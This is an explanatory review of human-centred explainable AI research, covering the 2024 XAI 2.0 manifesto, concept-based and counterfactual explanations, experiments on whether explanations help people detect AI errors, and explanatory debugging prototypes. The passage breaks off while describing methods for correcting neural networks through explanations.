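# Making AI explanations human-centred, understandable and interactive

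## What did the 2024 manifesto ask of explanations for people?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that develops methods for explaining to people why an AI system produced an output or how the system works. These methods are needed because most current systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read a reason directly from those numbers. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) date the field's formal start to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme on the subject and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation. Afroogh and colleagues credit the regulation with a "right to explanation" for algorithmic decisions.

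The field soon had many methods but little agreement on what its basic terms meant. In response, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2024) published a manifesto, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*. Its 19 authors, from computer science, philosophy, psychology and neighbouring fields, listed 28 open problems in nine categories and offered ideas for solving each. The fifth category, "Supporting the human-centeredness of explanations" (section 3.5), calls for explanations adapted to the people who receive them. Its four problems are making explanations understandable, building them from human concepts, keeping them tied to reality, and uncovering causes so that people can act.

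Studies of those people use a few terms that are often confused in everyday speech. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which the person uses to predict what it will do. According to Longo and colleagues, the field assumes that explanations achieve their goals by improving this picture. Trust is an attitude of confidence in the system, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. A driver may distrust a navigation app and still take the turn it suggests. Overreliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong.

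Experimenters do not always distinguish trust from reliance. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, measured trust by asking participants to rate eight statements about a model. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, counted how often participants' answers matched the model's and took frequent matches as a sign of trust. But matching the model's answer is a behaviour, and a participant who already knew the answer would match the model without trusting or relying on it.

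### One loan decision, two explanations

Take an invented model that scores loan applicants and approves those who reach 50. It starts everyone at a base score of 50 and arrives at 33 for one applicant. A feature attribution is an explanation that scores how much each input contributed to one output. Here it looks like this:

50 (base score) − 12 (income) − 9 (debt) + 4 (on-time payments) = 33

SHAP and LIME are common methods for computing such contributions. For an image, the usual display is a heatmap, which colours each region by its contribution.

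A counterfactual explanation states what would have to change in the input for the system to give a different output. Suppose the applicant owes 24,000 euros, the model takes off one point per 1,000 euros of debt, and the applicant's score is 17 points short of the required 50. The counterfactual is that the applicant would score 50 with 17,000 euros less debt and everything else the same.

The attribution shows what made up this score, while the counterfactual shows what change would have produced a different one. Income is the largest item in the attribution but does not appear in the counterfactual. The −9 for debt is also little help in deciding what to do, since bringing the debt down to the typical level would raise the score only to 42.

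Neither explanation shows what causes people to repay loans. Perhaps borrowers with little debt repay more often because they tend to have steady jobs. In that case, an applicant who paid off 17,000 euros of debt with an unrecorded loan from a relative would gain the 17 points without becoming more likely to repay.

### Making explanations understandable

The manifesto takes its standard from Tim Miller, who reviewed social-science research on how people explain things to one another. In his account, understandable explanations are contrastive, selective and social. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, want one or two causes picked from a long list, and expect the explainer to allow for what they already know. Both loan explanations are contrastive, since each compares 33 with 50. The counterfactual is more selective because it singles out debt. Neither is social, because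 a first-time borrower and a bank regulator would receive the same figures.

Longo and colleagues aim most of their criticism at heatmaps. They argue that many developers treat a heatmap as sufficient because a viewer can build a story around it. That story often comes from an expert and may mean little to a layperson, and it becomes hard to construct when the answer depends on how several things in the picture relate. The story may also be a guess. If a heatmap highlights a person's face and the classifier's output is "human", the network may have used the face's shape, skin colour, the mouth and lips, or some combination, and the heatmap is consistent with any of these.

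*A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, an article of February 2026, tests a classifier that labels some faces as young. Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, marked the top of the head for one woman and the eyes and one ear for one man. The heatmap does not explain why an ear should count towards youth, so viewers have to guess. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) add that viewers tend to favour interpretations that confirm what they already believed.

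Heatmaps sometimes work. In the manifesto's example, the heatmap for a "horse" image highlights a copyright watermark in the corner, so anyone can see that the classifier has learned a shortcut. The heatmap works here because the highlighted region has only one plausible meaning.

As a remedy, Longo and colleagues propose explaining in concepts, such as "the shape of whiskers" for telling cats from dogs, and showing sample images beside them. They point to an existing technique, concept relevance propagation (CRP), which traces the network's output back through its layers for one learned concept at a time. This produces a separate heatmap for each concept, so the viewer learns what the network detected as well as where. They also suggest software that builds explanations out of competing arguments, and methods that translate an explanation into a more familiar form. Doctors have already tried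 CRP, but the other suggestions are directions for research. None of the proposals does much to make explanations social in Miller's sense. A CRP heatmap, for example, is the same for every viewer.

### Building explanations from concepts

According to the manifesto, concept-based explanations have a problem of their own. People reason with coarse categories such as wheels and whiskers, while deep networks often rely on features people find hard to grasp. Researchers have several ways of connecting these features to human categories.

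The best-known is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). A user collects images that show a concept, say stripes, and images that do not. The network processes both sets, and the difference between its internal activations gives a direction, the concept vector. TCAV then measures how often a small shift in that direction raises the score for a class such as "zebra". Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, compute the vector as a plain difference of averages:

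CAV = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation for image segments that show the concept, and μ⁻ the mean for segments that show other concepts.

A concept bottleneck model is designed around named concepts. One part detects the concepts, and another makes a decision from them alone. Bogani and colleagues built a bird classifier that uses six concepts, including "striped chest" and "crested head".

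Longo and colleagues complain that nearly all this work concerns classification and regression, that few people have tried it in real applications, and that concepts differ between cultures and professions. They propose extracting concepts automatically, letting users define their own, arranging concepts in a hierarchy so users can choose the level of detail, and devising quality metrics.

Researchers have since developed working procedures for concept extraction and metrics. Elisha and colleagues use a language model to suggest candidate concepts and a segmentation model to look for them in images, then discard any concept that appears in fewer than 15% of a class's images. One of their metrics checks whether a concept vector aligns with the network's activations for new examples of that concept. The proposals for personal and hierarchical concepts are much vaguer, although the amount of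 detail in an explanation matters in practice. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) reports human studies in which explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts.

All this assumes that people understand concepts better than heatmaps, but section 3.5 reports no experiment that tests this. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, including manifesto co-author Wojciech Samek, compared the two directly in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (2025). They trained a network to sort images of the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. It classified 95.3% of held-out images correctly, and 88.0% of a second set that included images from other sources. Five experienced gastroenterologists then answered a questionnaire about Grad-CAM heatmaps, CRP heatmaps for the concepts "polyp" and "instrument", TCAV scores,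 and two displays that group typical images with the concepts behind them.

| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 | Doctor 4 | Doctor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | positive | positive | mixed | negative | positive |
| CRP heatmaps | negative | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| TCAV scores | positive | positive | negative | negative | positive |
| Preferred | Grad-CAM | typical images with concepts | Grad-CAM or CRP, depending on use | no explanations | Grad-CAM, CRP and TCAV together |

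CRP, the manifesto's own example, did worst of the methods in the table. Several doctors thought it carried too much information for use during a procedure. One who liked it saw Grad-CAM as useful for finding an abnormality and CRP for characterising it. Storås and colleagues concluded that the methods did not meet the requirements for clinical use, though they could help developers. The study collected five people's impressions by questionnaire and did not test whether any doctor understood the network better or diagnosed more accurately.

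Larger experiments have measured people's performance, and concept-based explanations did not help most in those either. In 2024 *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* reported a trial in which 501 people judged mushrooms with AI help. Groups saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, concepts or similar example images, and the example images improved decisions most. In 2022 *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* tested 240 people on identifying which attributes a model used. Those who simply compared inputs with the model's predictions did better than those who had concept-based explanations.

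Concept explanations can also confuse people. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people heatmaps, concept scores and typical image regions as explanations of a bird classifier. The static concept explanations confused 16 of them, partly because of how the display crossed out absent concepts.

The evidence from medicine is more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, found six evaluations of concept-based explanations. In the largest, 46 participants across six hospitals judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. For prostate scans, ten radiologists rated attribution methods poorly, and a companion study with ten participants found no gain in detecting lesions. Seven radiologists with interactive concept-based explanations reported good understanding and scored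 scans more accurately. However, these were separate studies with different designs, and the interactivity may have helped as much as the concepts. The review also lists a study in which five gastroenterologists preferred concepts to heatmaps. If that study is the one by Storås and colleagues, the review's summary does not match the doctors' answers.

The biggest recent trials did not compare concepts with heatmaps. Bogani and colleagues tested 705 people, but compared concepts with a label alone and with no help at all. Elisha and colleagues had 58 participants compare concept methods only with each other. For now, the manifesto's preference for concepts over heatmaps is a reasonable hypothesis with weak support.

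### Explanations "divorced from reality"

As AI systems grow more capable, they may use concepts that no one can explain to people, which Longo and colleagues call "reality drift". An explanation in familiar words would still sound plausible but would misdescribe how the system produced its output. They consider whether people and machines could share newly invented concepts, but are unsure this would work because the two store and process information differently.

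The gastroenterology study shows a mild form of the mismatch. To draw their "polyp" heatmaps, Storås and colleagues used channel 114 of the network for normal images and channel 421 for abnormal ones, so one human word covered two different channels.

Afroogh and colleagues object more generally that explanations added after training usually come from a simpler model that approximates the original, and users may not know how the two differ. The two models must differ, because a simpler model that matched the original in every respect would be an interpretable version of it, and nobody would need a separate explanation. This argument establishes that such an explanation leaves something out, but not whether the omission matters for a given purpose, which researchers can test.

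Elisha and colleagues run a test of roughly this kind. They blank out the region where a concept appears and measure the relative drop in the probability that the model assigns to its answer. If hiding a yellow beak does not change the probability of "hornbill", the beak did not matter to that output. A known weakness of the test is that an image with a blanked-out region differs from anything in the network's training data.

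The manifesto's solution is to hold someone accountable for how AI systems perform, and to choose forms of explanation that evidence could prove false. It also proposes research on ontologies (formal catalogues of the things in a domain and their relations) that would adapt as reality changes. This is the least concrete part of the category, with no accompanying method or experiment. The call for falsifiable explanations also depends on clear criteria for when an explanation is wrong, which the manifesto lists under negative impacts as something the field lacks.

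### Uncovering causes so that people can act

Longo and colleagues warn that standard methods for explaining a model after training do not separate causation from the correlations the model has learned, so they are a doubtful basis for action, although many people hope that explanations will reveal causes. For example, a factory manager who learns that a model predicts a breakdown needs to know what to fix. In the manifesto, Longo and colleagues look to counterfactuals and name five properties they should have.

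In the loan example, proximity means staying close to the applicant's actual situation, and a cut of 17,000 euros is a large departure from it. Sparsity means changing few inputs, and this counterfactual changes only one. Plausibility requires that the altered applicant resemble people who exist. Feasibility requires that this applicant could make the change, which is doubtful on a low income. Diversity requires the lender to offer other routes too, such as 10,000 euros less debt together with enough extra income for seven points. The properties can conflict, since one large change is sparse, but several small ones may be closer to the applicant's situation and easier to carry out. According to the manifesto, most methods address only some of the five.

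As a solution, Longo and colleagues propose using generative models to produce counterfactual examples. They cite a method that optimises for plausibility, sparsity and feasibility at once, which is specific enough to build on but leaves out proximity and diversity. They also want software that constructs causal graphs automatically, with help from stored knowledge about the world. They don't give a procedure for this, and they concede that finding causal relationships in observational data is extremely difficult.

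"Causal" can also refer to causes inside the model or causes in the world. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales (2026) looks for causes inside the model by erasing concepts from its processing to find the smallest sets that affect its output. The loan applicant's counterfactual also describes causation inside the model, so it could have all five properties without revealing anything about what makes borrowers repay. Better counterfactuals may still help people understand the model. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactuals that gave a range of values improved both participants' understanding and the trust they showed through their behaviour, compared with no explanation. Neither feature importance scores nor single-value counterfactuals improved both.

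### What the category leaves out

The manifesto covers interaction, the limits of user studies and misleading explanations outside its human-centredness category, apart from a passing mention there of feedback loops for refining concepts. It discusses interaction under adjusting explanations to stakeholders, where two sentences suggest that people should be able to refine an explanation. That passage does not mention conversational systems or explanatory debugging, in which users correct a system by editing its explanations, although Simone Stumpf, who helped to develop the idea, is a co-author. The category on evaluation covers the limits of studies with human participants.

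Longo and colleagues discuss misleading explanations under negative impacts, where they describe a "white-box paradox" in which the AI is wrong but its explanation persuades the user that it is right. Nothing in section 3.5 guards against this, and an explanation that is easier to understand may also be more persuasive.

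## Do explanations help people tell when the AI is wrong?

The white-box paradox has a counterpart, in which a poor explanation leads the user to reject a correct answer. The manifesto contains little evidence on how often either happens. Longo and colleagues complain that most evaluations examine properties of the explanation method and leave out the user. They add that user studies suffer from poor reproducibility and inappropriate statistics, and so provide "no solid evidence" that explanations are useful. Among other solutions, they propose supplementing human participants with AI-driven "virtual participants", which seems doubtful here because the question is whether explanations mislead real people.

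### Counting both kinds of mistake

Researchers often measure appropriate reliance with two fractions that Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023 and that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces. Participants answer on their own, see the AI's advice, and answer again. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the AI could have helped, and relative self-reliance (RSR) those where it could have done harm:

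RAIR = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = own right answers kept ÷ cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong

Both fractions leave out cases where the user and the AI agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) points out that such cases do not clearly show reliance.

In an invented set of 100 yes-or-no cases, the user and the AI are both right in 50 and both wrong in 10. The AI alone is right in 20, and the user alone is right in the other 20. In this example, the user always keeps an answer that the AI shares.

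| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer | 10 of 20 (RAIR 50%) | 14 of 20 (RAIR 70%) |
| Kept their own right answer | 14 of 20 (RSR 70%) | 10 of 20 (RSR 50%) |
| Right in the end | 50 + 10 + 14 = 74 | 50 + 14 + 10 = 74 |

Explanations leave accuracy at 74%, but the user follows the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. With a better AI, the same behaviour would raise accuracy and so look like progress, even though the user would still resist fewer of the AI's errors. If the AI alone is right in 30 cases and the user alone in 10, and the percentages in the table stay the same, the user gets 72 cases right without explanations (50 + 15 + 7) and 76 with them (50 + 21 + 5).

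*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with example cases raised relative AI reliance (RAIR, how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one) compared with feature-based explanations. But they lowered relative self-reliance (RSR, how often people keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong) compared with no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop in RSR running from 1.0% to 24.6%. *Explain To Decide* (2023), however, describes a study in which explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR.

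Researchers also disagree about how to measure appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found only 22 peer-reviewed studies since 2018 that measured such reliance through behaviour. They counted positive effects of the interventions in seven studies, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six.

### What earlier experiments found

Both failures were known well before the manifesto. Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) studied clinical decision support and found that fuller explanations increased trust but encouraged overreliance, while less detailed ones led people to rely too much on themselves. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021)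 tested "cognitive forcing", which makes users think before they can take the advice, for example by committing to their own answer first. This reduced overreliance but took more effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations could also reduce overreliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check.

### Answers that people cannot check

Large language models (LLMs) can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so the paradox may matter more for them than for a classifier whose explanation is a heatmap. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested it in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave each participant eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. The participants were high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to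 solve the problem, so they had to rely largely on any explanation they were given. For each problem, they saw an answer from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and judged whether it was correct. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, which is the text R1 generated before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth group read a one-sided explanation supporting the answer, and the fifth read arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the texts for the last two groups.

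| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

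The paper's appendix has slightly different accuracies for some groups, such as 53.1% for the answer alone and 57.5% for summaries. In both sets of figures, no group did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that they increase false trust. Their figures do not fit this conclusion well. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was highest when people saw no explanation. They suggest that these participants lacked the knowledge to tell right answers from wrong ones. If so, the explanations did inform people to some extent. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. The one-sided explanation fits the paper's description better,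 because it also raised acceptance of wrong answers, but only by 3.8 points, compared with 13.6 for right ones.

With 25 people per group, any of these differences could be noise. The significance tests compare each group only with the one that read arguments for and against, so they do not show whether traces or one-sided explanations differ from the answer alone. People who read arguments for and against were more accurate than those who saw only the answer (p = .032), but the drop in accepted wrong answers was not significant (p = .156). They accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read the one-sided explanation (p = .017), and there was no significant difference in accuracy between them and people who read the reasoning trace (p = .933). Neither of the two significant results would pass a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold when researchers run several tests and would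 require p below .0125 for the four comparisons on each outcome.

It is also unclear how the arguments against an answer help. In the paper's example, R1 solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer lists mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but R1 made none of them. Such arguments may encourage caution without giving any evidence about whether the particular answer is wrong.

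Participants said that the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of responses, although V3 had written it from the question and the answer alone. For R1's actual trace, the figure was 56.5%. In this experiment, participants judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% correctly. Most answers with an unhelpful trace were wrong, so a confusing trace was a useful sign of error.

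### Why a better score may not mean better judgement

Two larger experiments from 2026 used tasks in which participants could form their own view. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a given income. Each person made 20 decisions and got feedback after each one. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only these, and the rest also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

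Accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups (p = .44), but people followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed decisions and had less effect on reliance, perhaps because participants did not find them convincing. An exploratory analysis found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, so even neutral explanations can weaken people's judgement of the AI. The null result for accuracy agrees with a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which Marusich and colleagues cite as showing that explanations often add nothing to predictions alone.

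Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to decide whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. Each participant judged 16 listings, chosen so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants read explanations. Separately, half saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications, as well as its overall advice.

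The study counted reliance on the AI as "appropriate" only if the final decision was correct, so the measure is the same as accuracy. Explanations raised it from 61.8% to 63.9% among people who saw only the overall advice, and from 63.1% to 66.9% among those who also saw the separate assessments. The combined effect was significant in the preregistered one-sided test (p = .025), though its two-sided confidence interval just touches zero. When the advice was right, explanations increased the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, the share who overrode it went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which is no detectable change. People scored higher mainly because they followed the AI more, and there is no sign that they got better at spotting its errors.

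A little arithmetic helps to reconcile the experiments. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, and suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong advice alike by d percentage points. The user gains p × d points of accuracy from right advice and loses (1 − p) × d from wrong advice:

change in accuracy = (2p − 1) × d

The AI was right 75% of the time on the used cars, so following it ten points more often would add five points of accuracy. On the exam problems it was right half the time, and the same shift would add nothing. The exam study is therefore the clearest test of whether explanations improve judgement, but it was also by far the smallest. With an AI that is right about 70% of the time, as in the study by Marusich and colleagues, the gain would be four points. A smaller rise in reliance would be hard to detect in the accuracy figures, even before accounting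 for the extra reliance on wrong predictions.

The formula also suggests that as AI improves, accuracy will become a worse measure of whether explanations help people spot its errors. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a ten-point rise in acceptance would raise accuracy by nine points. Any explanation that made people accept the AI's answers more often would therefore look successful, even though people would also accept more of its wrong answers.

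More compliance can help, however. Participants in the car study would have scored 75% by following all the advice, more than any group did. They overrode right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. Their main problem was underreliance, and explanations reduced it a little.

More worryingly, when participants could see that the separate photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed, they followed right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Seeing the assessments disagree, which might have made participants more cautious, had no effect. Mishra and colleagues suggest that their displays showed people something about the system's reasoning without giving them new evidence about the car. This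 fits the earlier finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations help when they make checking easier. It might also explain why reasoning traces did comparatively well on the exam problems, since readers can try to follow the steps of a mathematical derivation.

### Telling people about the model's limits

If explanations do not reveal which answers are wrong, a system could at least warn people that some will be. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning with 418 people in the UK and an AI that looks for melanoma in images of skin lesions. Each person rated 15 cases, all shown with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a heatmap of the image.

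The five groups differed only in their introduction to the system. One saw no example predictions, one saw confident examples, one saw unconfident examples, and two saw one of each. One of those two groups also learned about a specific weakness: slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a great deal, even though the lesion was the same.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is, so the researchers measured how far each rating was from six benchmarks of the AI's actual performance, including its accuracy on the cases that person had seen. Compared with seeing no examples, learning about the weakness made a significant difference to case-by-case trust ratings on three of the six benchmarks and to estimates of the AI's accuracy on four. It made no reliable difference to scores on a general trust questionnaire. Whether the examples were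 confident or unconfident did not matter, and calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

Ventura and colleagues stress that the cases people happened to see mattered far more than the introduction. There were five sets of cases, and on average the set explained 30.6% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust was calibrated, while the introduction added 3.2%. Some of that gap is probably an artefact, because most of the benchmarks differ between the sets. Someone who rated every prediction at 70 out of 100 would look well calibrated in one set and badly calibrated in another. In the raw trust ratings, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%.

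The study therefore offers weak support for disclosing limits. Participants were not asked to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the study cannot show whether a warning would stop anyone from following a wrong one. Participants also barely distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy in their ratings, with correlations between .87 and .93.

### Showing people the evidence

Another remedy is to give users the material behind the answer so that they can check it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this in fact-checking. They showed 208 people eight claims each, with an AI's verdict and how certain it was. Participants could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, such as a contradiction between the documents. Participants then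 chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they had an explanation. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This is roughly what a designer would want, as long as readers can recognise a flawed explanation. They may not always be able to, since people in the exam study accepted more than half of the wrong answers that came with a one-sided explanation.

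The experiment cannot show that evidence reduces overreliance, because every group had access to it. Sun (2026) reprints the study in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* and presents it as an exploration of how evidence and explanations help people validate verdicts. The design may also have made participants unusually willing to check, because the documents were one click away and the researchers had removed the names of the sources, so participants could not just trust a familiar publisher. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier question-answering experiment in which participants overrelied less on answers with links to sources, yet opened a source only 22–28% of the time. The links may have worked mainly by making the answers look credible, which is safe only when the sources are good, as they were in that experiment.

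People who have time to read the evidence may not need the AI's answer. In a pilot, Warren and colleagues set no time limit and asked people whether each claim was true. Several concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers added a five-minute limit and instead asked people whether they would use the AI's prediction. People without time to read all the evidence have to decide which predictions to check. In the main study, people who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. If this holds outside the experiment, the people most exposed to persuasive but wrong explanations are also the least likely to open the documents that could show the errors.

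## Can users correct an AI through its explanations?

People who notice an error usually cannot fix its cause. A spam filter lets them mark a message as wrongly sorted, but not point out which words caused the mistake. Explanatory debugging lets them do this by editing the system's explanation of its prediction. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) proposed the idea for programs that learn from one person's data, because only that person can judge whether the result is right.

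A prototype called AutoCoder labelled passages of research transcripts with codes such as "seeking information". Users could highlight words or punctuation as the reason for a label, and the program gave these extra weight. In a test with 74 people, all four versions of AutoCoder explained each prediction and accepted such corrections. Only one version, which added charts of the program's confidence and of how often it used each label, led to a significant improvement. With that version, people's explanations improved the classifier's score by 18% on average, compared with using only the labels they had changed. Individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain.

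With the other three versions, many corrections did more harm than good. One of these gave more detail about the program's logic, such as which absent words had counted towards a label, and people found it the most frustrating.

### From principles to a prototype

Five years later, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) set out principles for the approach in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* and built EluciDebug to follow them. EluciDebug looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, which were hockey and baseball in their experiment.

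| Principle | Design choice in EluciDebug |
|---|---|
| Be sound (don't describe the model as simpler than it is) | A naive Bayes classifier, which is simple enough to explain as it is; a word cloud sizes words by the model's own probabilities |
| Be complete | A chart of every word the classifier uses, the size of each folder, and the confidence of each prediction |
| Don't overwhelm | The classifier starts with only 10 words |
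| Be actionable | Users add words, remove them, or drag their bars up and down in the chart that explains them |
| Be reversible | Unlimited undo |
| Always honour feedback | An edit keeps its influence as the training data grows |
| Show incremental changes | Arrows mark rises and falls in confidence, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has just changed |

A complete explanation of a text classifier could overwhelm people, since the classifier may use thousands of words. Kulesza and colleagues avoided this by limiting the classifier to few enough words that an explanation could cover them all. In offline tests, they found no gain from letting the classifier use 50 words instead of 10.

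### What dragging a bar does

For each folder, a naive Bayes classifier takes the folder's share of the training messages and multiplies it by the probability of every word in the new message. The folder with the larger product wins. The probability of word n in folder c is:

Pr(word n | folder c) = (pₙ + Fₙ) ÷ (sum of all p + sum of all F)

Fₙ is the number of times the word occurs in that folder's training messages. The smoothing term pₙ, normally 1, acts like an imaginary extra occurrence, so a word that has never occurred in a folder does not reduce the whole product to zero. Dragging a word's bar upwards adds more imaginary occurrences.

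Take an invented case with a vocabulary of 10 words and 40 counted words in each folder. "Stanley" occurs twice in hockey and never in baseball:

hockey: (1 + 2) ÷ (10 + 40) = 3/50

baseball: (1 + 0) ÷ (10 + 40) = 1/50

The word "stanley" is three times as likely in hockey. If the user drags its hockey bar up until the smoothing term is 5, the hockey probability becomes (5 + 2) ÷ (14 + 40) = 7/54, and the ratio rises to about 6.5. With folders of equal size, a message whose only known word is "stanley" would go from 75% likely to be about hockey to about 87%. The larger denominator also makes every other word slightly weaker evidence for hockey.

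The edit would have less effect as the user labelled more messages if EluciDebug made no further adjustment. For example, if all the hockey counts doubled and the smoothing terms stayed the same, the probability would fall from 7/54 (13.0%) to 9/94 (9.6%). EluciDebug scales the smoothing terms up with the counts, which keeps the probability at 13.0% (14/108).

### What the experiment found

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. The classifier began with 10 labelled messages, and participants could label another 1,185. Forty people used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version that had no explanations and only let them label messages. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of messages put in a folder that belong there with the share of messages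 belonging in that folder that the classifier finds.

| Average per person | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 of the classifier people worked with | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words as features | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

EluciDebug users got about twice as much improvement from each action as the other group, and they rated their version as more helpful. But the comparison of 0.85 with 0.77 gives them an advantage, because the other group's classifier always used 10 words chosen by the software. EluciDebug users started with 10 words, added 34.5 on average and removed 8.2, so their classifiers ended with about 36.

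When the researchers retrained the classifiers on all the words in the labelled messages, the group that had only labelled messages scored higher than the EluciDebug group. This analysis used the EluciDebug users' labels without their edits to words, yet their score was 0.87, no worse than the 0.85 they had reached with the edits. In this task, then, editing the explanation mostly made up for a limit on the classifier's vocabulary that the designers had imposed to keep the explanation readable. Editing is more useful when there are few messages to label, for instance when someone has just created a folder.

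The evidence on understanding is also weaker than it looks from the totals. In the test, people saw three short messages about swimming and tennis, then explained how a classifier trained on them would sort 12 others. Only the EluciDebug group had a chart of important words for these messages in front of them. Most of the difference in scores came from words with no obvious link to either sport (6.8 against 2.8 out of 8), which the chart would have helped people find. So the test partly measured whether people could read an explanation, rather than whether they had formed a better mental model.

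Neither group understood the role of folder size, with average scores of 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8. Most people in both groups got none of these questions right, although EluciDebug displayed folder sizes in its explanation of every prediction. Across all participants, those who understood the system better tended to have better classifiers (a correlation of .28). This could be because EluciDebug users scored higher on both, so it does not show that understanding helped anyone make better corrections. The experiment also did not vary explanation and correction separately, so it cannot show which produced the benefits.

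### Teaching a neural network what to ignore

Editing EluciDebug's bars changes the numbers the classifier uses, so the effect is direct and predictable. Deep networks have no equivalent of the weight for the word "stanley". *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that retrain the model on the corrected explanation instead. In its example, a network mistakes a husky for a wolf because the wolves in its training images stood in snow. A heatmap highlights the snow, and the user marks it as irrelevant.

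One method, CAIPI, makes several copies of the husky image, replaces the snow with random values, keeps the label "husky" and adds the copies to the training data. The snow no longer predicts anything in these copies, so the network learns to classify them without it. Another method, "right for the right reasons", leaves the data alone and changes what training minimises:

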